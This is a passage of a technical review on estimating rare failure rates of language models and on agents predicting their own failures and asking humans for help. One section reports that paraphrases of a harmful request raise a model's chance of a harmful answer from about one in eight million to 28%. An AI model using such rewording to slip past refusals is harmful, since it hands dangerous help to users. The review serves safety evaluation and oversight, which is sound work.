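which is the average of d ln p(y)/dα over the failures. For each sampled failure, the token probabilities show how fast that exact text becomes more likely as α rises, and averaging these values gives the slope.

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed at α = 4.5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.5, its estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about one in 32,000. Because the distance is long, a slope 10% too shallow would make the estimate 2.3 times too high.

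Beyond a certain point almost every output fails and the curve flattens, so a slope measured there is too shallow and the extrapolated rate is too high. ALE looks for where the straight part ends by measuring how far the outputs at each α have moved from those at α = 0, which takes extra samples but no labels. Even if the curve is straight where it is measured, it may not be straight further down. Suppose the line predicts one failure in a million, but the fine-tuned model also fails once in 100,000 outputs for a reason that fine-tuning didn't affect. The true rate would then be about eleven times the estimate.

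Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, and some counts contained as few as five failures, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. ALE mainly reduced the number of labels needed. On short pieces of code, it labelled 14,300 of its 50,200 rollouts, while an importance-sampling method that used labels to search for its proposal labelled all 56,100 of its rollouts.

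### Failures the proposal never produces

The same experiments show how importance sampling can miss a failure region in a language model. Twelve of the 41 rates are for complete functions, which can fail in several ways, and the table lists five of those twelve. Estimates are divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 is a perfect estimate. The second column gives the share of the counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the failures at ALE's measuring point.

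| Counted failure rate | Failures also seen at the measuring point | ALE | Importance sampling, same rollouts | Importance sampling, labelled search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

In the first row, importance sampling on the same rollouts gave an estimate of about 1% of the true rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate. The sample gave no sign that the estimate was too low, because the interval reflects only the kinds of failure in the sample. In the second row, one rare failure with a large weight probably caused the elevenfold overestimate.

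ALE did better in those rows because it uses the observed failures only to find the level and slope of the curve. The sample doesn't need to include every kind of failure, as long as the overall rate follows the line. When the sample included most of the relevant failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate. Testers don't know which situation they are in, because calculating the second column requires the direct count that these methods are meant to avoid. Running both methods on the same rollouts, as ALE does, at least shows when they disagree.

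### Spending more samples on promising beginnings

Testers can also do without a proposal distribution by sampling only from the original model and choosing which unfinished answers to continue. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for this from molecular simulation. Suppose the model has started 100 answers, each representing 1% of the total probability. At a checkpoint, 95 look ordinary and five look as if they may end in failure. The method draws 50 copies from each group and continues them all. Each ordinary copy now represents 95%/50 = 1.9% of the total probability, and each suspicious copy represents 5%/50 = 0.1%. If four suspicious copies and no ordinary ones end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.4%.

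The estimate is right on average no matter how the method groups the answers, but poor groups make it vary more. A judge's score carries little information after only the first few words of an answer, so Liu and colleagues group answers at first by the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and later by the judge's score.

The main test used a small model that writes children's stories, with toxic text as the failure. For one prompt, about one story in 80,000 was toxic. The best grouping was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling, but the estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the failure rate. The average over 40 runs was within 4.2% of the reference value. Part of that agreement is luck, because the average has a standard error of about 25% and the reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories.

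By the same measure, Angell and colleagues' method was only about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling on this prompt. Importance sampling with a poor proposal can therefore need more samples than direct sampling. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues' estimates were closer to the reference values than those of the two proposal-based methods. But in two of the three categories, with failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, their estimates varied about as much as direct sampling estimates would have, or slightly more.

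Liu and colleagues' method had its clearest advantage when the definition of failure changed after sampling, which matters in practice because companies revise their safety rules. They lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. The change raised the true failure rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Their estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low. The latter method's proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that the new definition also counted as failures.

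Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly edit a finished answer. They cut it at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours unusual answers. They then combine samples taken with several strengths of this preference and reweight them. Their example is a small story model that occasionally writes hard-to-read text. Yang and colleagues report that the method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, because changes to one answer seldom lead to a very different kind of failure.

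### Searching for prompts that cause failures

When the prompts vary, importance sampling can draw the difficult ones more often. Kim and colleagues do this for their templates of school mathematics problems, using the cross-entropy method. The search starts with every name and quantity equally likely, and over ten rounds it shifts probability towards the values that appear in the failures. The final test samples from a mixture of the resulting distribution and the original one.

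The saving depends on how concentrated the failures are. In the problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction was 2/7. If the other 18% were scattered evenly, sampling 2/7 more often could save at most a factor of about 1/0.18 = 5.6, because finding those failures would still require ordinary sampling. The measured savings ranged from a factor of 2.39 to 5.39, depending on the settings.

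The largest saving, a factor of 156, came from a problem in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. Its failures were strongly concentrated on two quantities, and the search could favour both. Across the 17 model-problem pairs in the same setting, the median saving was a factor of 4.6, and for one pair there was no saving. Kim and colleagues also chose the best combination of search size and test size after seeing the results, whereas a tester would have to choose it in advance.

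These results concern a system that answers each problem many times and takes the most common answer. In the Gemini example, the saving was 156 with 16 answers per vote, but only 1.06 with four. Voting removes occasional errors but leaves those a model makes nearly every time, which are easier to trace to particular values. The method is less useful for a system that answers each problem only once, or for a model that fails on many kinds of problem.

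Precise estimates can distinguish models that look equally good on a benchmark. On one problem, with 16 answers per vote, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. Both would score above 99.9% on an ordinary test.

### Searching inside the model

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025) study how to estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice. The model always outputs its top choice, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. Some of their methods search for prompts that produce the token and then reweight them. When the token is very rare, the search often finds no such prompt, and the estimate is zero.

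Another of their methods, QLD (quadratic logit decomposition), works with activations near the end of the model. It splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines each of the first parts with each of the remainders. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, enough to include some that produce a rare token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but in real models they may be related. Parulekar and Liu blame this for QLD's overestimates, which are largest for the rarest tokens.

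Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, applies multilevel splitting to the same activations. Splitting relies on small random changes, which are difficult to make in text because replacing one token can change the whole meaning, whereas activations can change gradually. The method scores each activation by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the most likely other token, and raises the required score in stages until the target token is the most likely. It keeps the changes realistic by using a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary prompts.

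The estimate's accuracy depends on how well that distribution fits. If its tails are too thin, the method will underestimate rare events, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of their largest underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. Like QLD, the method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce, and so count failures that can't happen. Both methods estimate the chance of a single token in models with one, two or four layers. These are much simpler cases than the failures that matter most, such as harmful advice, which can take many forms and may become recognisable only after several sentences.

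### From tested prompts to future ones

Users will send prompts that nobody tested. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues used extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to forecast the resulting risk. They estimate Q(c) for a sample of prompts, fit a trend to the riskiest ones, and extend it to the larger number of prompts expected in use. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, then

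P(at least one of n prompts has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 1,000 has a risk of failure above 10%, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt, and a sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. These figures describe the riskiest prompt in a sample, whereas the expected number of failures depends on the average risk.

Jones and colleagues thought estimating Q(c) by sampling would take too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in. That misses all the other ways of giving the same harmful advice. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates instead. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests to make forecasts and the other 70% to check them, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, and there were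 25 of each request, so nearly every request in the second group also had paraphrases in the first. The test therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for requests on new subjects.

The risk of a harmful answer is also sensitive to wording. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million, and for the riskiest paraphrase it was 28%. Part of such a gap can come from choosing the highest of 25 uncertain estimates, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produce harmful answers sooner. The one-in-eight-million estimate is harder to check, since even 10,000 answers without a failure would only put the risk below 0.03%. If the original request's risk were 0.03%, the paraphrase would still be more than 900 times as risky. A failure model that treats prompts with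 the same meaning as equally safe could therefore be badly calibrated.

Forecasts also depend on where the prompts come from. StrongREJECT requests are much more dangerous than ordinary conversation, so a failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in everyday use. Angell and colleagues chose small sets of leading or harmful prompts partly because ordinary ones caused too few failures to check their method. They suggest building a model of typical users and estimating failure rates on the prompts it generates, but haven't done so.

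### Judges and access

More efficient sampling can't correct a judge's false alarms, which can outnumber rare failures however many samples the testers add. If the judge also guides the search for a proposal, the failures it misses cause another problem, because nothing steers the search toward them. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided LLM judges by checking the structure of short expressions with a program and running tests on complete functions, but few failures in ordinary conversation are so easy to check automatically.

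Most of these methods also need more access than outside testers have. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and ALE needs the full next-token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning. Developers have this access, and so does anyone studying a model with downloadable weights. Liu and colleagues' method can work without internal activations by grouping unfinished answers by the judge's score alone, but its estimates are then usually less accurate. Kim and colleagues' method needs only the prompts and the answers, so they could test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public. But it also needs a template that lists everything that can vary.

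Failure rates are harder to estimate for agents because a rollout may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning and many exchanges with a user. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both reasoning and multi-turn exchanges but haven't tested them. The weights would vary even more than for a single answer, because they multiply over every exchange. Testers would also need to simulate the user, and unrealistic responses could make the estimate wrong even if every token probability were exact.

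## Agents that predict their own failures and ask for help

An agent in the middle of a task needs to estimate how likely its current attempt is to fail, so that it can stop or ask for help in time. Researchers have tried three sources for this estimate. The first is the agent's stated confidence, a number that a language model writes next to each action. The second is a probe, a small network that takes the agent's internal activations as input. The third is a sequence predictor, which takes as input a record of the steps so far, such as the probabilities the agent gave to its own actions.

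An agent's stated confidence, a probe and a sequence predictor can all be trained on whether each run eventually succeeded. For stated confidence, that outcome determines a reward. A probe usually learns to predict the outcome directly from the activations at each step. Probes and sequence predictors can also be trained to match their own prediction one step later.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

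Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state, at every step, the chance that its run would succeed. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The reward for a stated confidence c was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the whole run succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so stating the true probability of success earns the most on average.

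In one experiment, the model learned from recorded runs of its untrained version. It received a run up to some step, then wrote an action and a confidence. It also earned credit for repeating the recorded action and for using the right format. AUROC here is the chance that a step from a successful run gets a higher confidence than a step from a failed one:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, adjusted for both |
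|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training clearly improved the ranking, but in two of the three environments the step number and output length predicted success better than the trained confidence. As in the robot tests, failed runs often continue until time runs out, so most late steps belong to failures. A confidence score that fell as the run went on would therefore get a good AUROC without giving early warning. The last column removes the effects of step number and output length. Before training, the adjusted values were between 0.479 and 0.534, so training did add some information beyond them.

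The average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, a signal that needs no training, also did well. Before training, its AUROCs were 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806, much better than those of the model's stated confidence. On ALFWorld, it even beat the trained confidence.

The exact form of the reward made little difference to the ranking. On WebShop, six forms had AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping intervals. One was based on absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule, but AUROC can't be used to detect that because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

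### How much of the gain is the base rate

Hathidara also trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task and four versions of the reward. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara acknowledges. About 5% of the steps belonged to successful runs, so an agent that always stated the average success rate would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. In the first three steps of each run, where about 20% of steps belonged to successful runs, the trained agents did slightly better than an agent that always stated the average, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157 compared with about 0.151 to 0.162.

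The agent's ranking of those early steps is better evidence of learning, because the step number barely predicts the outcome there. The AUROC for these steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded only for the right format did not clearly improve on either measure.

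The agent mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the early AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no clear improvement. The trained agent could therefore help decide at the start which tasks to hand to a person, but there is little sign that it got better at noticing when a particular attempt was going wrong. In live TextWorld runs, the within-task AUROC did improve by 0.07 over the first three steps, though part of that gain may have come from the agent stating its confidence more consistently.

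Successes were rarer than failures in the live ALFWorld test. The untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its runs, but only 5.7% of its steps came from successes because its failed runs were about four times as long as its successful ones. Training lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

For an agent that fails once in 500 runs, the same reward would push confidence towards 100%. Six attempts at a task would include a failure only about 1.2% of the time, so the agent would seldom see both a success and a failure at the same task. The reward would also barely differ between good and poor forecasts, since stating 100% when the true chance of success is 99.8% lowers the expected reward by only four millionths.

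### Training on wrong predictions

A model can also learn from its mistaken forecasts without any reward for confidence. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model answers a question and then, before seeing the result, predicts success or failure or says it is uncertain. If it predicts success and fails, or predicts failure and succeeds, the method multiplies the training loss for that answer by 1 + α. The predictions aren't trained directly, but they can improve along with the answers because the same network produces both.

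Zhang and colleagues tested this on the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Their main measure is the share of predicted successes that turn out to be failures:

| Extra weight on | Science questions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Random answers | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 25.0% | 39.3% |
| Wrong predictions, α = 0.5 | 20.9% | 36.2% |
| Wrong predictions, α = 1 | 23.9% | 33.6% |

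Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. On science questions, weighting all failures more heavily achieved most of the improvement, because nearly all the wrong predictions there were failures that the model had expected to be successes. If an agent rarely fails and nearly always predicts success, nearly all its wrong predictions will also be unexpected failures, so this method would differ little from weighting all failures more heavily.

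In conversations with several turns, the more common mistake was to predict failure and then succeed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, 5.3% of predicted successes failed. The method lowered this to 3.1% with α = 1 and to 2.5% with α = 2. But at α = 2 the model predicted failure almost every time, and 16.0% of all its predictions were wrong, compared with 12.2% at α = 1. A model can improve the main measure, the share of predicted successes that fail, by predicting success less often, so testers also need the overall error rate. The model can only answer "success", "failure" or "uncertain", so an agent can't use its forecasts to distinguish a 1% chance of failure from a 10% chance.

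### Learning from the next prediction

Robots that follow written instructions often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) train predictors to estimate, at every step, the chance that such a robot will succeed. They show that the prediction with the best expected Brier score at each step is the expected outcome given everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the value function and have standard methods for estimating it.

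One of these methods is temporal-difference learning. Instead of comparing every prediction f with the final outcome Y, it compares each one with the next:

loss = Σ (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − Y)².

The sum covers every step before the last step T, and only the last prediction is compared with the real outcome. The target f_{t+1} comes from a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps training stable.

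Suppose the robot has held a cup loosely in 100 runs, and 20 of them failed. In one more run, it starts from a new position, grips the cup loosely and succeeds. A predictor trained on final outcomes would estimate that the new position never leads to failure. One trained with temporal-difference learning would estimate about a 20% chance of failure, because runs with a loose grip have failed at about that rate. This helps when failures are scarce, because the predictor can use failures seen after a loose grip to estimate the risk of any starting position that leads to one. But the estimate can be wrong, for example if the new position makes a loose grip harmless in a way the predictor can't detect.

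The table compares training on final outcomes with temporal-difference learning, on tasks that were not in the predictor's training data. Some predictors use the robot's internal activations, and others use only the sequence of its action probabilities or similar outputs.

| Robot policy | Activations: Brier score | Activations: AUROC | Outputs: Brier score | Outputs: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
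| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.255 → 0.218 | 0.69 → 0.65 | 0.206 → 0.197 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real robot | 0.213 → 0.153 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.344 → 0.192 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.162 → 0.100 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.152 → 0.107 | 0.54 → 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.148 → 0.163 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.158 → 0.141 | 0.83 → 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.288 → 0.215 | 0.57 → 0.68 | 0.243 → 0.228 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
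| π0, simulated | 0.172 → 0.097 | 0.65 → 0.83 | – | – |

The Brier score improved in ten of the eleven comparisons. The ranking improved less consistently, and for predictors that read activations it got worse in three of six cases. The comparison also changes the loss from log loss to squared error, which could explain part of the gain in Brier score. On the real robot running π0-FAST, half of the runs failed, so always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the probe trained on final outcomes did worse than this.

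Predictors that read only outputs did about as well as those that read activations, which is useful when a company doesn't give outsiders access to its model's internals. Without this training, the raw action probabilities forecast poorly, with AUROCs mostly near 0.5. A robot moving an empty gripper may be unsure whether to open or close it, but that uncertainty is unrelated to whether the task will succeed.

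### Predicting the kind of failure

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that predicts how likely a robot is to fail and which of ten types of failure to expect, such as a failed grasp, a wrong object or getting stuck. The type matters because a robot that is about to drop a cup needs different help from one that is reaching for the wrong cup.

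The training labels included the moment each failure began. The probe learned to give a high risk score to every step of a failed run up to that moment, and later steps were left out of training. This makes sense for an early warning, because a probe trained on later steps would learn to recognise failures that had already happened, such as a dropped cup. On LIBERO-X, a large set of simulated tasks, the other labelling schemes lowered a measure of early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

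Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest kinds of failure, which left seven in simulation and five on a real robot. The table gives the average accuracy across kinds, for failed runs in which the probe raised an alarm:

| Test | Top prediction correct | Random guess | Correct kind in top three | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar tasks | 34% | 14% | 65% | 43% |
| Simulated, new tasks | 26% | 14% | 60% | 43% |
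| Simulated, new skills | 20% | 14% | 56% | 43% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 54% | 20% | 88% | 60% |
| Real robot, new tasks | 22% | 20% | 70% | 60% |

The probe provides information about the kind of failure, but on new tasks a robot that chose its remedy from the top prediction would usually choose wrongly. The robot could more realistically prepare for the most dangerous of the three most likely kinds.

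The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the kind and starting time of each failure from video, for about one cent per failed run, so the accuracies measure agreement with its labels. *FailBench* (2026), which tested models that judge from recordings whether a robot succeeded, gives some reason for caution about these labels. The models were reliable when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. On assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60.

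Unlike an alarm calibrated only on successful runs, this probe can also have a guaranteed detection rate. For each possible threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues test whether the held-out runs give strong enough evidence that the false-alarm rate is below one limit and the early-detection rate is above another. With limits of 20% and 35%, they could certify a threshold in seven of 14 trials. Both limits held in all seven on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in five and the detection limit in four.

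Each trial used 92 to 120 failed runs for calibration. The researchers consider the few tens of failures in a smaller set of tasks too few for this kind of guarantee, and the car in the running example has only 20.

### When asking is worth it

Let A be the cost of asking for help, F the cost of a failure and p the chance that the agent's next action will fail. Acting costs pF on average. Asking costs A, if the person who answers always chooses a safe action. The agent should therefore ask when

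pF > A, or p > A/F.

These are the total costs over the car's 10,000 actions, counted in questions:

| Policy | A failure costs 100 questions | A failure costs 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Always ask | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ask only beside large white vehicles | 1,100 | 10,100 |

At a ratio of 1 to 100, the limit is 1%, so the agent only has to recognise large white vehicles, which a fairly rough failure model can do. At 1 to 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, almost exactly the agent's failure rate everywhere else, so always asking in those other situations is about as good as never asking.

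The agent could do better if it could divide the rest of its driving into safer and riskier parts. Suppose it fails 0.05% of the time in two-thirds of that driving and 0.2% of the time in the other third. Asking for help beside large white vehicles and in the riskier third would lower the total cost to about 6,700.

Telling a 0.05% failure rate from a 0.2% one takes a lot of data. With 6,000 labelled actions from one region, engineers would expect three failures at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. If they treat seven or more failures as a sign of the higher rate, they will be wrong less than 5% of the time, whichever rate is true. If the region makes up 1% of the driving, they would have to review about 600,000 randomly sampled actions to collect those labels.

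A forecast's format can also be too coarse to distinguish between small failure rates. Hathidara's agent states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, so success rates of 99.95% and 99.8% both round to 100. An agent with a failure limit of 0.1% would need a finer scale or a way to express confidence as odds.

An alarm can be informative without changing whether the agent should ask for help. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated data, about 58% of runs failed. With a detection rate of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, Bayes' rule gives a 71% chance of failure after an alarm. If only 0.2% of runs failed, the same rates would give a 0.35% chance of failure after an alarm and 0.16% without one. If a failure is 1,000 times as harmful as a request for help, the agent should ask whenever the chance of failure is above 0.1%, so it should ask whether or not the alarm goes off.

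### When the person has blind spots too

The rule so far assumes that the person who takes over never fails. If the person would fail with probability h, asking costs A + hF, and the agent should ask only when

p − h > A/F.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) studied such a team in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*. The agent in their driving game had trained on a three-lane highway without ambulances and had learned to ignore the features that identify them. The simulated person could handle ambulances but not trucks. The researchers trained one model to predict the agent's blind spots and another to predict the person's. The agent drove if its predicted probability of a blind spot was no higher than the person's, which is the rule above with no penalty for asking.

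To train these models, the researchers first looked for features that helped predict the person's demonstrated actions but that the agent's policy did not use. When the agent and the person would act differently, they labelled the situation a blind spot of the agent if one of those features was present, and otherwise treated the difference as a mistake by the person. In the simulator, where the agent's policy was the best possible, they labelled a situation a blind spot of the person if the person's predicted action was much worse than the agent's.

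The simulator supplied far more data than the demonstrations, so simply combining the two would have made the person look much less reliable than the agent. The researchers instead estimated how common each kind of blind spot is. Let a be the share of real situations that are blind spots of the agent, b the share that are blind spots of the person and n the share where both are safe. Then

b / (b + n) = share of blind spots in the simulator

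a / (a + n) = share of blind spots in the demonstrations

a + b + n = 1.

If those shares are 20% and 10%, the solution is a ≈ 8%, b ≈ 18% and n ≈ 73%.

In both the driving game and a version of Catcher, the team earned nearly as much reward as one with the best possible hand-off policy, and much more than the agent or the person alone. Choosing the right features was essential. Trees were green in the simulator but red in the test, and without the feature-selection step, the model associated red trees with the agent's blind spots and always gave control to the person.

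The equations leave out situations that are blind spots for both, such as an ambulance among trucks. The hand-off rule would still choose whichever was less likely to fail, even if both were likely to. A real car would need a third option, such as slowing down or stopping.

Engineers could also train the agent with hand-offs in mind. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar train a model to optimize the performance of the team of human and model, so that it focuses on cases that are hard for people and requests human input on cases that are hard for the model.

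### How asking changes the data

When a person takes over, nobody finds out whether the agent's own action would have worked. If the failure model overestimates the risk in a region, the agent stops acting there and always asks for help, so it produces no new evidence about its failures and the error can last indefinitely. Where the model underestimates the risk, the agent keeps acting, and its failures may eventually correct the estimate.

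Suppose an agent asks for help wherever its estimated failure rate exceeds 0.1%. It has acted 200 times in each of 100 regions, and its true failure rate is 0.05% in all of them. By chance, it will have failed at least once in about ten regions. One failure in 200 actions gives an estimated rate of 0.5%, so an agent that relied on these raw rates would ask for help in those ten regions from then on, although it is no worse there than elsewhere. It would need more than 800 further actions without a failure in a region to bring the estimate below 0.1%, but it no longer acts there on its own. For the same reason, it would not notice if a software update fixed a real weakness.

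One remedy is to keep collecting verdicts even when the agent asks for help. The agent can record the action it would have taken, and the person can say whether that action would have been acceptable. If judging every action is too much work, the person can judge a random sample. With a 5% sample, collecting 800 verdicts would take about 16,000 visits to the region.

Engineers also need to randomly check situations where the agent does not ask for help, and to weight the results. If the car gets a verdict on all 100 actions beside large white vehicles and on a random 5% of the other 9,900, the 595 verdicts would contain 10.5 failures on average, a rate of 1.8%. Counting each randomly checked action 20 times corrects the expected rate to 0.2%. But each failure found in the random checks then counts as 20, so the estimate is 0.1% if those checks find no failures and 0.3% if they find one.

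The noise would be even greater if engineers checked all actions at the same rate. If an action fails with probability p and engineers check it with probability e, each failure they find counts 1/e times, and the variance of the estimated total is roughly the sum of p/e over all actions. For a fixed number of checks, the variance is smallest when e is proportional to √p. The car fails about 100 times as often beside large white vehicles, so engineers should check those actions about ten times as often. If they spread 595 checks evenly over all 10,000 actions, the relative error of the overall failure rate would be about 92%. Checking ten times as often beside large white vehicles lowers it to about 71%, hardly better than the 72% from checking all of those actions and 5% of the rest. The error stays large under both plans because there are so few failures.

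In active querying, the agent asks for labels on the cases that should teach it most. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), the agent estimates how likely each action is to be the best in its situation. After each episode, it requests feedback only on the actions where this is most uncertain. With simulated trainers, this sped up learning in most tests, which included three simple games and blood sugar control in simulated patients with diabetes.

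This kind of uncertainty is a poor guide to blind spots. In Erskine and colleagues' method, the uncertainty about an action's value shrinks as the agent repeats the action. A car that has driven past thousands of large white vehicles would therefore be unlikely to ask for help with the next one, even if it was an ambulance. An agent that asks for help when it is uncertain also needs random checks, because only those reach the cases where it is confident and wrong.

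Comparing chosen queries with random ones also shows how much the choice adds. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a robot-failure detector that learns first from rough signals in the robot's movements and then from a few labelled runs. Even when the researchers picked those runs at random, a detection score for whole runs rose from 36 to 77 for the policy π0, though only from 36 to 46 for OpenVLA. Much of the benefit of active querying may therefore come from simply having some labels.
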